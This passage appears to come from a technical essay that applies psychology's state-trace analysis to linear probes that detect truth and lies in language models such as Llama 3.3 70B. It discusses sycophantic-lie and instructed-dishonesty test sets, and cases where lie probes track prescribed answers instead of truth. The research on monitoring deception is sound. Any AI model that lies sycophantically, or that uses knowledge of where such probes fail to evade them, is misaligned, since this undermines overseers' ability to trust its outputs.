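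Von Klinski and colleagues did not look for reversed associations among their probes, so the following calculation is new. It uses the AUROCs they published for Llama 3.3 70B. The measures are the scores of two probes, Marks/Bürger Lie and Zou RepE, and the conditions are the three confounder sets, in which truth is opposed to compliance, likelihood or a character's private belief.

| Test set | Marks/Bürger Lie | Zou RepE |
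|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 0.105 | 0.069 |
| Likelihood | 1.000 | 0.588 |
| Persona belief | 0.791 | 1.000 |

If one latent variable, θ, explained both columns, each test set would have a single value of θ. This value might be how clearly the model's activations separate true answers from false ones in that set. The probes could differ in how sensitive they are to θ, but θ would determine both scores.

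From likelihood to persona belief, the Marks/Bürger Lie score falls by 0.209 and the Zou RepE score rises by 0.412. These two sets alone give a crossover, which a single θ could explain if it raised one probe's score and lowered the other's. But both scores rise from compliance to likelihood, by 0.895 and 0.519, so a single θ would have to move both in the same direction. If both rise with θ, then θ must be higher for likelihood than for persona belief to explain the Marks/Bürger Lie scores, but lower to explain the Zou RepE scores. If both fall with θ, the two requirements are swapped and still contradict each other.

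Sampling error is unlikely to explain the differences. The likelihood and persona-belief sets each contain 100 true and 100 false answers, so a standard formula gives a standard error of 0.032 for the score of 0.791 and 0.040 for the score of 0.588. The smallest of the four differences, 0.209, is more than six times the standard error of 0.032. The formula assumes independent answers, but the published examples in each set look very similar. The difference would still be significant even if each group of 100 answers were equivalent to only about a dozen independent ones.

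The two probes also score the same answers, so their errors are probably correlated. If an odd answer distorts both scores, it moves them in the same direction. That kind of error couldn't easily have made likelihood and persona belief move in opposite directions.

Because this pair of probes could have been picked for its striking result, it helps to check how common reversed associations are across pairs. With three test sets, two probes show a reversed association exactly when their rankings have different sets in the middle. Persona belief is in the middle for four of the nine earlier probes on Llama and likelihood for the other five, so 20 of the 36 possible pairs show a reversed association. Ten of those pairs include Cooney DYL or Goldowsky-Dill Roleplay, whose scores on likelihood and persona belief are too close to rank with confidence. The other ten all include one of the two Marks/Bürger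 probes, and their differences are large.

The result is less clear on other models.

| Test set | Gemma 3: Marks/Bürger Lie | Gemma 3: Zou RepE | Gemma 4: Marks/Bürger Lie | Gemma 4: Zou RepE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 0.035 | 0.000 | 0.044 | 0.026 |
| Likelihood | 0.836 | 0.870 | 0.999 | 0.302 |
| Persona belief | 0.000 | 0.601 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Gemma 3 also shows a reversed association, but it depends on the gap between two Marks/Bürger Lie scores, 0.000 and 0.035, both close to complete inversion. On Gemma 4, the two probes rank the sets in the same order. A single latent variable could explain that, but Marks/Bürger Lie scores so close to perfect on two of the sets that a real difference between those two sets might not show.

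On Llama, the two probes' scores are therefore not both monotonic functions of a single quantity. This rules out a simple account in which both probes read the same truth signal and the test sets differ only in how hard that signal is to read.

### Different mixtures of the same features

The reversed association doesn't show that either probe reads truth. Like the crossover, it could come from two probes that give different weights to the same two features, neither of which is truth. In the invented example below, the gap on a feature is its average value for true answers minus its average value for false ones, and a probe's gap is the weighted sum of the two feature gaps. If the spread of scores stays the same, a larger gap means a higher AUROC, and a gap of 0 means an AUROC at chance.

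| Invented test set | Gap on feature 1 | Gap on feature 2 | Probe with weights (2, 1) | Probe with weights (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like compliance | −1 | −1 | −3 | −3 |
| Like likelihood | 2 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| Like persona belief | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The probes' gaps come in the same order as the published scores. Both probes are inverted on the compliance-like set. The probe with weights (2, 1) does best on the likelihood-like set, where the other is at chance, and the probe with weights (1, 2) does best on the persona-like set.

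An extension of state-trace analysis can test some claims about mixtures. *Signed difference analysis*, a post on the mathematics blog The Matroid Union, explains it using Coltheart's two-route model of reading aloud. In that model, made-up words test only one route, irregular words test only the other, and people can read familiar regular words by either. If one reader does better than another on both made-up and irregular words, the model predicts that this reader won't do worse on familiar regular words. That prediction holds whatever the relation between skill and test score, as long as more skill never lowers a score.

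The published scores allow a rough version of this test, which is again a new calculation. It uses the Marks/Bürger Lie and Zou RepE scores as stand-ins for two latent variables and checks whether a third probe's score could depend on both and rise with each. If so, the third score can't fall from one test set to another when the other two both rise. Adding the two persona tests makes five sets. The first two scores are both higher on each of the other four sets than on compliance, and both higher on the test where each answer follows its own prompt than on the shared-persona test.

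Of the seven other earlier probes, six also rise in all five comparisons. The seventh, Goldowsky-Dill SD, falls in all five, as it would if it measured the same things with its sign reversed. Two latent variables are therefore enough to explain how every earlier probe ranks the five sets on Llama. This only weakly supports shared features, because any probe passes if it does worst on compliance and better with each answer's own prompt than with the shared persona.

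Von Klinski and colleagues' new probe fails the test. Its score fell from 1.000 on compliance to 0.976 with the shared persona, while the scores of Marks/Bürger Lie and Zou RepE both rose steeply. The new probe therefore can't just be adding what those two probes measure. It could be subtracting one of the quantities or measuring something else.

Marks/Bürger Lie and Zou RepE also read different layers, 20 and 34, and different tokens. Henson points out that if two brain regions do the same job but receive input from different earlier regions, the earlier regions may already have changed the order of the conditions. A reversed association between the two regions then shows only that processing differs somewhere, either in them or before them. Likewise, the 14 layers between the two probes could change which test sets are easy, even if both probes detect the same feature. Training both probes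 on the same layer and token would rule out this explanation.

### When one quantity reverses anyway

The case against a single latent variable depends on monotonicity, which is a stronger assumption than it looks. Dunn and Kirsner claimed that a reversed association can appear only if the underlying processes are functionally independent, meaning that the level of one doesn't determine the level of the other. Kadlec and van Rooij disproved this with a short counterexample in *Beyond Existence*.

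They imagine a task whose score is t₁ = p₁ + p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the levels of two processes. Raising either level while holding the other fixed raises the score. But p₁ determines p₂ through the equation p₂ = −p₁², so p₂ falls as p₁ rises from zero. The score is therefore t₁ = p₁ − p₁², which rises until p₁ reaches 0.5 and then falls. The example also includes a second task, whose score depends only on p₂.

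| p₁ | Task 1: p₁ − p₁² | Task 2: −p₁² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 |

The two scores change in opposite directions between the top two rows and in the same direction between the bottom two, which makes this a reversed association. Adding 1 to every p₂ value would avoid the negative numbers without changing the pattern. The earlier three-step argument still holds, because task 1 isn't monotonic in p₁. But each part of the system is monotonic on its own, so checking the parts separately wouldn't have revealed the problem.

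Kadlec and van Rooij also showed that a reversed association does establish that two processes are independent if each task depends on only one of them and any link between them is monotonic. If the tasks share processes, a reversed association is guaranteed to show independence only when all the functions are monotonic in the same direction. Under that assumption, though, a crossover is already enough to reject a single process.

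Linear probes can reproduce the counterexample exactly. Let p₁ and p₂ be the gaps between true and false answers on two numbers in an activation. A probe with weights (1, 1) has a gap of p₁ + p₂, and a probe with weights (0, 1) has a gap of p₂. If the test sets differ in only one underlying quantity, but changing it moves (p₁, p₂) along a curve instead of a straight line, the two probes could still show a reversed association.

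Psychologists have found plausible examples of such behaviour. Ashby and Bamber discuss a well-known model of how people sort objects that vary on two dimensions into categories. Its parameter w is the share of attention given to dimension 1. In a task where only dimension 1 matters, performance improves as w rises from 0 to 1. In a task where both dimensions matter equally, performance improves until w = 0.5 and then gets worse. Varying w alone therefore produces a state-trace curve that rises and then falls. A researcher who assumed the curve must be monotonic would wrongly conclude that more than one parameter was varying, which is why Ashby and Bamber call this assumption "both strong and unnecessary".

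Henson reports a similar objection by the psychologist Mike Page. Part of the brain's hearing system is a map in which each place responds most strongly to a particular pitch. Suppose one place responds most to 400 hertz and another to 500. When a tone changes from 200 to 400 hertz, both places respond more. When it changes from 400 to 500, the first responds less and the second more. This is a reversed association, although only the pitch varied. Henson replies that whether the two places have different functions depends on the level of description, because they detect different pitches but belong to a map that has one function as a whole.

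### Monotonicity in probe scores

Monotonicity is most plausible for probe scores when the conditions change only the distance between true and false answers along one fixed direction in the activations. The gap between a linear probe's average scores for true and false answers is then a fixed multiple of that distance. If the spread around those averages also stays the same, AUROC never falls as the distance grows, or never rises if the probe's sign is reversed.

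A probe's score can rise in the middle layers and fall later without violating the monotonicity assumption, which only requires the score to change monotonically with the latent variable. The latent variable may itself rise and fall with depth, in which case both scores should rise and fall together.

The assumption is less safe when researchers edit activations by different amounts. A small push along a truth direction might make true and false statements easier to tell apart, while a large one might disrupt the model enough to make them harder to tell apart. If another probe's score rose throughout, the two measures would show a reversed association even though only the strength of the edit varied.

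It is also less safe when the test sets differ in many ways. The three confounder sets have different instructions, questions and answer formats, so there is little reason to expect the gap between true and false answers to stay on one line. Multiple latent variables are a natural explanation for the Llama result, but a single quantity that moves the gap along a curve would also fit. Three points can't distinguish these explanations, because a single curve can always pass through them.

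Researchers who use probes have an advantage over psychologists because they can inspect the activations directly. For each test set, they could subtract the average activation for false answers from the average for true ones at the same layer and token. If the difference vectors all point along one line and the activations have a similar spread across test sets, a single latent variable with monotonic scores is a reasonable description of that layer. If the vectors point in clearly different directions, more than one variable may be changing, or a single variable may follow a curve through activation space.

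Gradual changes would help tell these apart. Von Klinski and colleagues' guessing game uses 16 rounds to make the false answer more likely. Researchers could instead stop the game after 2, 4, 8 or 16 rounds, and repeat each version with and without a format rule that the true answer breaks. Plotting one probe's AUROC against another's would give two traces of four points, like those for upright and upside-down pictures. If both scores fell steadily as rounds were added, monotonicity would be easier to believe. If the traces then overlapped but lay on separate curves, the format rule would have to affect the scores through something other than the quantity the extra rounds change.

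## What a count of latent variables says about separate systems

On Llama, a single latent variable doesn't easily explain the scores of Marks/Bürger Lie and Zou RepE. Concluding that two separate mechanisms inside the model produce those scores is a further step. Psychologists have argued for years about whether that step is ever justified, mostly in research on how people learn categories.

### The dispute over category learning

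In a typical experiment, people see patches of stripes and learn from feedback to sort them into categories A and B. In a rule-based task, the category depends on one feature, such as whether the stripes are wide. In an information-integration task, it depends on a combination of width and angle that is hard to put into words. According to a theory called COVIS, people use a system for explicit rules in the rule-based task and a separate system that learns by practice in the information-integration task. In a rival theory, the generalized context model, a single system handles both tasks by comparing each new item with examples from both categories.

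COVIS predicts many dissociations. For example, delaying feedback should harm information-integration learning more than rule-based learning, while a distracting memory task should harm rule-based learning more. In a 2017 review, Ashby and Valentin listed dozens of studies that had confirmed such predictions and called the results strong collective evidence for separate systems.

In *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019) re-analysed 63 datasets from 28 of the papers in that review. They tested whether a single latent variable could explain the average scores on both tasks, assuming that both scores rise whenever the variable does.

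| Task that the experiment should mainly affect | Datasets | One latent variable rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Information-integration | 40 | 7 |
| Rule-based | 10 | 2 |
| Both, in different ways | 13 | 1 |

The bottom row is the most surprising, because opposite effects on the two tasks are the most likely to produce a non-monotonic plot. The one exception was an experiment in which pressure to earn a cash bonus helped information-integration learning and hurt rule-based learning. Stephens and colleagues concluded that a single latent variable, such as degree of learning, would "often be sufficient to account for the results".

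Some of the experiments that did not reject a single latent variable may have had too little data to reveal a second, so failing to reject one variable is not in itself evidence for it. Some of the ten rejections may also be false alarms. With a significance threshold of 0.05, about three of 63 tests would reject a single latent variable by chance even if it were always the right explanation.

Averaging over people can also make it look as if there is a second latent variable when no individual has one. Suppose everyone scores 0.5 on both tasks before training. Halfway through, they score 0.75 on the rule-based task and 0.55 on the other, and by the end they score 0.9 on both. If everyone in condition A is halfway through, the averages are 0.75 and 0.55. If condition B has equal numbers of untrained and fully trained people, the averages are 0.7 and 0.7. Condition A is then better on the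 rule-based task and condition B on the other, although degree of learning alone explains every individual's scores. According to Stephens and colleagues, such averaging produced the only evidence for two latent variables in a 2012 paper by Dunn, Newell and Kalish. A probe's accuracy is an average over statements, so a test set that mixes very easy and very hard statements could have the same effect.

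### Parameters and systems

The psychologist Gregory Ashby, who helped develop COVIS, had already objected to such uses of the method in *Is state-trace analysis an appropriate tool for assessing the number of cognitive systems?* (2014). He argued that state-trace analysis counts the parameters that vary, meaning the numbers in a model that have to change to account for different conditions. A two-system model can produce a plot that needs only one latent variable if the experiment changes only one of its parameters, while changing two parameters of a one-system model can produce a plot that needs two.

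In his reply to Stephens and colleagues, *State-trace analysis misinterpreted and misapplied* (2019), Ashby called their conclusion "preordained" because no result could have counted in favour of two systems. They preferred a single system when one latent variable was enough, because it was simpler, and when one was not enough, they allowed that a single system with several parameters might still explain the data.

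Ashby also denied that a single system is always simpler. The usual statistical measures of a model's complexity depend on its number of adjustable parameters, not its number of systems. COVIS predicted many of the dissociations in advance with no adjustable parameters, whereas the generalized context model makes no predictions about delayed feedback or distracting tasks. This is an advantage for COVIS, although it predicted only which task would suffer more, not by how much.

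In *State-trace analysis — Misrepresented and misunderstood*, Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2020) replied that they had never presented the method as the "final arbiter" of theories about cognitive systems or as a direct measure of simplicity. They thus concede much of Ashby's point about systems, but their objection to the original evidence still holds because most of the 63 datasets don't require a second latent variable.

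Dunn, Kalish and Newell (2014), in *State-trace analysis can be an appropriate tool*, also agreed that the method can't count systems. They thought no statistical method could, because psychologists have no agreed definition of a system. Warning people about this, they wrote, is like labelling a car to say that it won't take you to Mars. They maintained that experiments can determine the number of latent variables, and that this number is useful evidence in an argument about systems.

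Dunn and colleagues' strongest argument is about single dissociations. Suppose a distracting task lowers rule-based scores and seems to leave information-integration scores unchanged. One latent variable that raises both scores could explain this if the information-integration scores really fell slightly, but not if they rose slightly, because the two scores would then have moved in opposite directions. A dissociation is exactly on the boundary between these cases, so they concluded that even 100 dissociations would not support multiple systems if one latent variable could explain each.

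Ashby compares the studies to tosses of a coin. One head is weak evidence that a coin is biased, but 63 heads in a row are strong evidence. This is a good reply if each result was more probable under COVIS than under its rivals. If COVIS predicts the direction of an effect and a rival makes both directions equally likely, each confirmed prediction doubles the odds in favour of COVIS, and ten independent ones multiply them by 1,024. But if a single system would produce the same direction, perhaps because one task is harder, the odds don't change no matter how many studies there are. Ashby says that in most cases nobody knows whether the generalized context model could account for the dissociations. The studies also aren't independent, since many came from his own laboratory.

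### How several latent variables can look like one

Dunn and colleagues describe three ways a model with several latent variables can produce a plot that one latent variable could explain. In the simplest, the experiment changes only one of the variables.

It can also happen that both measures combine the latent variables in the same way. Suppose observers have to say whether a faint light appeared. Their answers depend on how well they can detect the light and on how willing they are to say yes. A plot of hits (saying yes when there was a light) against false alarms (saying yes when there wasn't) can reveal both latent variables. A plot of overall accuracy against hits minus false alarms can't, because if half the trials have a light,

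accuracy = (1 + hits − false alarms) / 2

The points lie on a straight line no matter what varies. In the extreme case, two probes with the same weights would get identical scores on every test set, however many things varied in the activations.

Finally, the conditions may change several latent variables together. For example, a researcher could test the truth-only and likelihood-only probes from the Paris example on plain statements about cities, from famous to obscure. For obscure cities, the model may separate true statements from false ones less clearly and also assign them more similar likelihoods. Both probes' scores would then fall together and, plotted against each other, trace a single rising curve, even though the probes read different latent variables.

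Marks/Bürger Lie and Zou RepE ranked the three confounder sets in the same order on Gemma 4, which is therefore only weak evidence that they read the same signal. Dunn and colleagues recommend testing other kinds of conditions, because a coincidence becomes less plausible each time one latent variable is enough to explain the results. In the Paris example, adding negated statements would separate the two probes.

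### The flight of a cannonball

Ashby and Bamber use a cannon to show that people can know exactly how something works and still disagree about how many processes it involves. An experimenter varies the angle of the cannon, the amount of gunpowder and the weight of the ball, then measures the ball's greatest height, its time in the air and the distance it travels. If air resistance is negligible, everything depends on the ball's initial horizontal speed, u, and its initial vertical speed, v. With g for the acceleration due to gravity,

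height = v² / 2g  time = 2v / g  distance = 2uv / g

The experimenter can adjust three things, but gunpowder and weight affect the shot only by changing the ball's speed, so two parameters are enough. The table gives the results of three shots, with g rounded to 10 metres per second squared.

| Shot | u (m/s) | v (m/s) | Height (m) | Time (s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20 | 20 | 4 | 120 |
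| B | 10 | 30 | 45 | 6 | 60 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 45 | 6 | 180 |

From shot A to shot C, time and distance both increase. From A to B, time increases and distance decreases. Together, these two comparisons form a reversed association, which correctly indicates that more than one quantity varied.

Ashby and Bamber then imagine three observers. One says the ball's flight is a single process because Newton's laws explain all of it. Another counts two processes, one that sets the ball's speed and one that sets its direction. The third also counts two, but separates the horizontal motion, which gravity doesn't affect, from the vertical motion, which it does. All three views are reasonable, and no further measurements would decide between them.

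The number of parameters a plot reveals also depends on which measures we choose. Height and time both depend only on v, so plotting one against the other always gives a single rising curve. Someone who measured only those two would find one latent variable in the same flights.

### Defining a single system

Because psychologists had used the word "system" without defining it, Ashby and Bamber proposed a definition based on the reasoning behind lesion studies. In a single-system model, the same core equations predict the scores on both tasks, and a small change to any one parameter changes both scores or neither. A multiple-systems model combines the outputs of two or more such systems, and at least one parameter affects some systems but not others.

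They then proved that a state-trace plot can't distinguish the two kinds of model unless it contains a horizontal or vertical segment. Part of the proof is a recipe for a single-system model that reproduces any set of scores. It has two parameters, a and b, and predicts

task 1 = (a + b) / 2  task 2 = (a − b) / 2

Setting a = 1.1 and b = 0.5 gives scores of 0.8 and 0.3. Raising a by 0.2 changes the scores to 0.9 and 0.4, while raising b by 0.2 instead gives 0.9 and 0.2. Changing either parameter affects both tasks, so the model counts as a single system, yet suitable values of a and b can produce any pair of scores. The proof also includes a method for the reverse, splitting any single-system model into two systems with the same combined output.

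Ashby and Bamber show that the two theories from the category-learning dispute, the generalized context model and a simplified version of COVIS, can each produce every type of plot, from a single rising curve to points that fill a region. This answers the possible objection that nobody would propose the earlier models as theories of the mind, and that realistic models might still be distinguishable.

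A horizontal segment means that one score changed while the other stayed the same. Ashby and Bamber say this would rule out every single-system model, although no experiment could distinguish a perfectly flat line from a very slight slope. The claim seems too strong even in theory, because the definition of a single system only restricts changes to one parameter at a time, and experimental conditions can change several at once. For example, if a and b in the recipe above both rise by 0.1, the score on task 1 rises by 0.1 and the score on task 2 doesn't change.

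### Single dissociations on a rising curve

Stephens and colleagues wrote that many dissociations "disappear" under state-trace analysis. Ashby and Bamber replied that this can be true only of double dissociations, by which they mean crossovers between two conditions. A curve that never falls can't contain a crossover. Conversely, if the data contain no crossovers, both scores rise or stay level as their sum rises across conditions.

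A rising curve does not rule out a single dissociation. In the earlier example of a shared resource, mild damage lowered only the hard task's score, yet a line that is flat in one place and rises in another passes through all the points. The dissociations in most of the 63 datasets therefore remain, but explaining them does not require a second latent variable.

The curve's direction matters for probes. Two probes with opposite signs can produce a falling curve, where every pair of conditions forms a crossover unless there is a tie.

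### Identical networks with different learning rates

Yeates and colleagues tested state-trace analysis on networks they had built, so they knew how many systems there were. They used simple recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and keep a copy of their previous internal state as extra input. Each network had two input units, 20 hidden units, 20 units for the copied state and two output units. Its task was to predict the next symbol in a sequence of Xs and Ys.

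The sequences consisted of groups of three symbols. For some networks, the third symbol in a group always matched the first, as in XYX, and for others it always differed, as in XYY. The input didn't mark where each group began. Control networks received all eight possible groups equally often, so they had no rule to learn. To measure learning, the researchers calculated how much larger a network's errors were on symbols that broke the rule than on symbols that followed it, then compared this difference with the same difference in the controls.

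The researchers trained 128 networks at each of two learning rates, 0.15 and 0.4. The learning rate controls how much a network adjusts its connections after each error. All the networks had the same design, and the researchers expected a higher rate only to speed up learning. They measured progress at seven points during training and plotted learning of the "same" rule against learning of the "different" rule. If a higher rate only sped up learning, both sets of seven points would lie on one curve, with the faster networks further along it.

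They found two curves instead. The higher learning rate improved learning of the "same" rule relative to the "different" rule. Predicting one score from the other with a straight line gave an adjusted R² of 94.6%. Adding the learning rate as a predictor raised this to 98.1%, a statistically significant improvement.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with a simpler network. They removed the copied state, supplied the previous symbol directly as input, and fixed the connections from input to hidden units, which left only one layer of connections to train. This time the points from both learning rates fell on a single line, which explained 99.4% of the variance. Adding the learning rate didn't significantly improve the prediction (p = 0.3).

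The statistical test has weaknesses. It compares the points with one straight line, so a single bent curve might also have failed it. The seven points for each learning rate also aren't independent, because they come from the same networks. The researchers also relied on how the plot looked, describing the two curves as clearly separate.

Yeates and colleagues had not expected two curves from a recurrent network, which most psychologists would call a single system. They suggest that the learning rate affected different parts of the network differently. The network has two layers of trainable connections, and what it learns early changes the copied state that it learns from later. They conclude that state-trace analysis can detect several processes within one system, and that these processes may be much smaller than the separate systems psychologists had in mind.

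The result is less surprising given that two things varied, the amount of training and the learning rate. In the simple network, a higher learning rate had the same effect as more training, so one latent variable was enough. The second curve is a sign that the two had different effects in the recurrent network. It would be a mistake to look for a "same" module and a "different" module, since each network learned only one of the rules.

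### Two latent variables and one direction

Explaining probe scores can take two latent variables even if the model represents truth along only one direction. Suppose h₁ is the only number in the activation that differs on average between true and false statements, and another number, h₂, varies for unrelated reasons, such as sentence length. One probe reads h₁ alone, with weights (1, 0), and another adds the two numbers, with weights (1, 1). In the invented test sets below, h₁ has a standard deviation of 1 among true statements and among false ones.

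| Test set | Gap between true and false on h₁ | Standard deviation of h₂ | AUROC, weights (1, 0) | AUROC, weights (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 0.983 | 0.749 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

Both scores rise from set A to set C, but from A to B one rises and the other falls. The two latent variables behind this reversed association are the size of the gap, which is related to truth, and the amount of variation unrelated to truth.

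The reversed association on Llama could have a similar cause. Marks/Bürger Lie and Zou RepE might share one direction but pick up different kinds of unrelated variation, which the likelihood and persona-belief sets contain in different amounts. The inverted scores on compliance would then mean that the shared direction isn't truth, or at least that it is reversed on those questions. To test this, researchers could measure the spread of each probe's scores among true answers and among false answers in each set, as well as the gap between the two averages.

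Finding two directions would not establish that a model has two modules or circuits, meaning separate groups of components that each do one job, because the same neurons can contribute to both directions and the same later layers can use both. A single direction does not imply a single mechanism either, since several parts of a model can contribute to it. Researchers have to intervene on components to find out which ones produce or use a direction.

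## Probes that work on one kind of truth and fail on another

When a truth probe works on one kind of item and fails on another, some researchers take this as evidence of separate representations. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct on seven sets of questions, including trivia, biology and arithmetic. The probes transferred well among the trivia sets but mostly poorly elsewhere. Azizian and colleagues concluded that models probably have several geometries of truth that are "irreconcilable and highly task-dependent".

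### Four explanations for a failed transfer

A probe trained on statements of kind A might score near chance on kind B for several reasons. The model may represent truth separately for the two kinds. It may instead have a single truth feature, which the probe missed because it learned something else that correlated with truth in the training data. The activations may encode the truth of B statements, but in a direction that the context has shifted or rotated. Or the model may not have computed whether B statements are true, at least by the probed layer.

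Researchers usually follow up a failure by training a new probe on B, or one probe on both kinds.

| Explanation | New probe trained on B | One probe trained on A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Separate features for A and B | works on B | can work on both by adding the features |
| One truth feature that the first probe missed | works on B | works on both |
| Truth shifted or rotated in B | works on B | works if some direction suits both |
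| Truth of B absent | fails on B | fails on B |

Training a new probe on the statements where the first one failed can rule out absence, but it can't decide between the other explanations. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements about how many of two listed cities are in a given country. It scored 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained on such lists scored 0.82. Judging by the first probe alone would therefore have underestimated how much the activations reveal about the longer lists. For equations with three operations, even a probe trained on them scored only 0.59 when the prompt asked whether the equation was correct. Absence is a reasonable explanation there, although the information could also be in a form that a linear probe can't read.

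### The truthfulness spectrum

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* argues that researchers have been too quick to infer separate representations. Its main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B and five types of truth: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical ("Paris is the capital of France"), logical, fictional ("Peter Pan can fly") and ethical. Each type had about 1,200 statements, except the ethical type, which had 4,000 short descriptions of actions to judge as wrong or not wrong.

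The researchers also built two sets of lies. For sycophantic lies, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again as a user who claimed expertise and suggested an answer. If the model dropped its original answer to agree with the user, they counted the reply as a lie. In the matching honest case, the same user suggested the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't tell the lies from the honest replies by detecting agreement.

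In the expectation-inverted set, a prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and a true or false statement follows. The user expects a falsehood, so the researchers counted the true statements as lies. A probe that followed literal truth would score near 0 on this set.

Every probe scored above 0.95 on the kind of item it was trained on, so missing information is unlikely to explain any failure. Probes trained on one of the five types also did well on the others; the definitional probe, for example, scored 0.99 on empirical statements. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on both sets of lies. On the expectation-inverted set, this means their outputs did not consistently match either literal truth or the user's expectation.

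A probe trained on the expectation-inverted set scored about 0.28 on the five types. Reversing its sign would give 0.72, so it had partly learned to detect literal falsehood. This is evidence against complete separation, because a probe for something unrelated to the five types would have scored about 0.5.

The researchers then trained one probe on all the sets together. It did about as well on each set as the best probe trained on a single set, so a single direction can work for all these kinds of truth. The researchers conclude that general truth directions exist and that training on one kind of truth often fails to find them.

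#### Comparing the probes' weights

Azizian and colleagues also supported their conclusion by comparing the probes' weights using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of weights point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Most pairs scored below 0.5. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports lower values, with no pair above 0.31 across three benchmarks and five models.

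But two probes can have very different weights and still give the same scores. If h₂ is always 0, then weights of (1, 5) and (1, −5) score every statement identically, although their cosine similarity is −0.92. Real activations can come close to this, because most of the variation in their thousands of numbers lies along relatively few directions. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) points out that a feature's "direction" can mean either the weights that best separate two classes or the shift that would turn one class into the other. The best weights also depend on unrelated variation, so they can differ between two datasets even if the shift is the same.

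*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* uses a measure that takes account of how much the activations vary:

similarity = wₐᵀΣwᵦ / √(wₐᵀΣwₐ × wᵦᵀΣwᵦ)

Here wₐ and wᵦ are the two probes' weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer scores, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test items, which makes the close fit less surprising. If a probe trained on those items ranks them almost perfectly, another probe with closely matching scores will also do well. The measure therefore predicts where transfer will fail but doesn't explain why the probes disagree.

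#### Erasing directions one at a time

The researchers also looked for directions that work on some kinds of truth and not others. They trained a probe on all the sets, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what was left, and repeated the process. The first five directions worked across the sets. They then removed directions shared by smaller groups of sets. After that, new probes trained on a single set were still accurate on that set but fell towards chance on the others.

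In a separate experiment, the researchers used an erasure method called LEACE to make one type of truth unreadable to linear probes, then trained new probes on the other types. Each new probe still worked perfectly on its own type but now transferred to only some of the others. They conclude that truth directions range from general to specific.

The erasure results show that no single direction carries everything that separates true from false in these datasets. They are weaker evidence that the narrower directions represent kinds of truth. Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the statements, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have introduced accidental cues. Those cues could differ between sets.

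Counting directions can also overstate the number of representations. Suppose a model copies one truth value into two activations, h₁ and h₂. True and false statements differ by 2 on average in each, but independent noise has a standard deviation of 1 in h₁ and 2 in h₂. The best probe has weights (4, 1) and an AUROC of 0.94. After a researcher removes that direction, a probe trained on the remainder still has an AUROC of 0.70. The researcher would then have two truth directions at right angles, even though the model computed truth only once.

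Chat training also affects how separate sycophantic lies look. Probes trained on four of the truth types scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in both Llama 70B and Llama 8B before chat training, but 0.62 (70B) and 0.59 (8B) in the chat versions. In two Qwen models, chat training lowered the score only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily, so the apparent separation depends partly on how they train the probe.

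### Why joint training doesn't settle the matter

A linear probe can combine features that the model keeps separate. In an invented, noise-free example, h₁ separates true from false statements of kind A, and h₂ does the same for kind B.

| Kind | Gap on h₁ | Gap on h₂ | AUROC, weights (1, 0) | AUROC, weights (0, 1) | AUROC, weights (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

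Training on both kinds of truth produces the weights (1, 1), which work perfectly on each. But only the probe computes this sum, and the model doesn't need to. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* raises the same possibility for its own general directions.

Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all seven of their question sets did about as well as one made by adding the weights of seven separate probes. They argue that overlapping directions would have interfered with each other when added. But directions that point the same way reinforce each other, so a single shared direction could also produce this result.

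A better test is to leave one kind of item out of the training data. If a joint probe has only added up separate features, it should fail on a kind that needs another feature. Azizian and colleagues trained on six question sets and tested on the seventh, and performance dropped substantially. But six sets may be too few. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained on more than 40 datasets and found that greater variety improved transfer to new tasks, while the number of examples mattered less. The joint probe in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* was trained on examples of every kind in its main test, so its success there doesn't show whether it only added up separate features.

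A probe's success on a kind of truth it wasn't trained on can also mislead. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained probes on lies about one subject and tested them on two others, and all six transfer scores were 1.000. But the prompts for the different subjects shared a template, and Nyoma acknowledges that the probes may have learned to detect it.

Adding features can't explain every success of a joint probe, though. Suppose the activations contained only literal truth and whether the prompt called for dishonesty. A probe would need a positive weight on truth for ordinary statements and a negative one for the expectation-inverted set, so no single choice of weights would work for both. A joint probe that works on both must be using something in the activations that already combines truth with the user's expectation. It can't be a detector of literal truth, because it ranks true statements above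 false ones in the ordinary sets and below them in the inverted set.

### Perfect aliasing

In Jayabahu's secret-bit game, the true bit and the prescribed answer always match with allies and always differ with rivals. A probe trained only on ally conversations could therefore be tracking either one, and neither more ally conversations nor a better training method can show which.

The table gives invented scores for four rival conversations from a probe trained only on allies.

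| Conversation | True bit | Prescribed answer | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

If the probe tracked truth, A and B would score above C and D. In only one of the four pairs does this happen, where B scores above C, so the AUROC for truth is 0.25. If the probe tracked the prescribed answer, C and D would score higher. This happens in the other three pairs, so the AUROC for the prescribed answer is 0.75. The two values add up to 1 because the labels are opposite.

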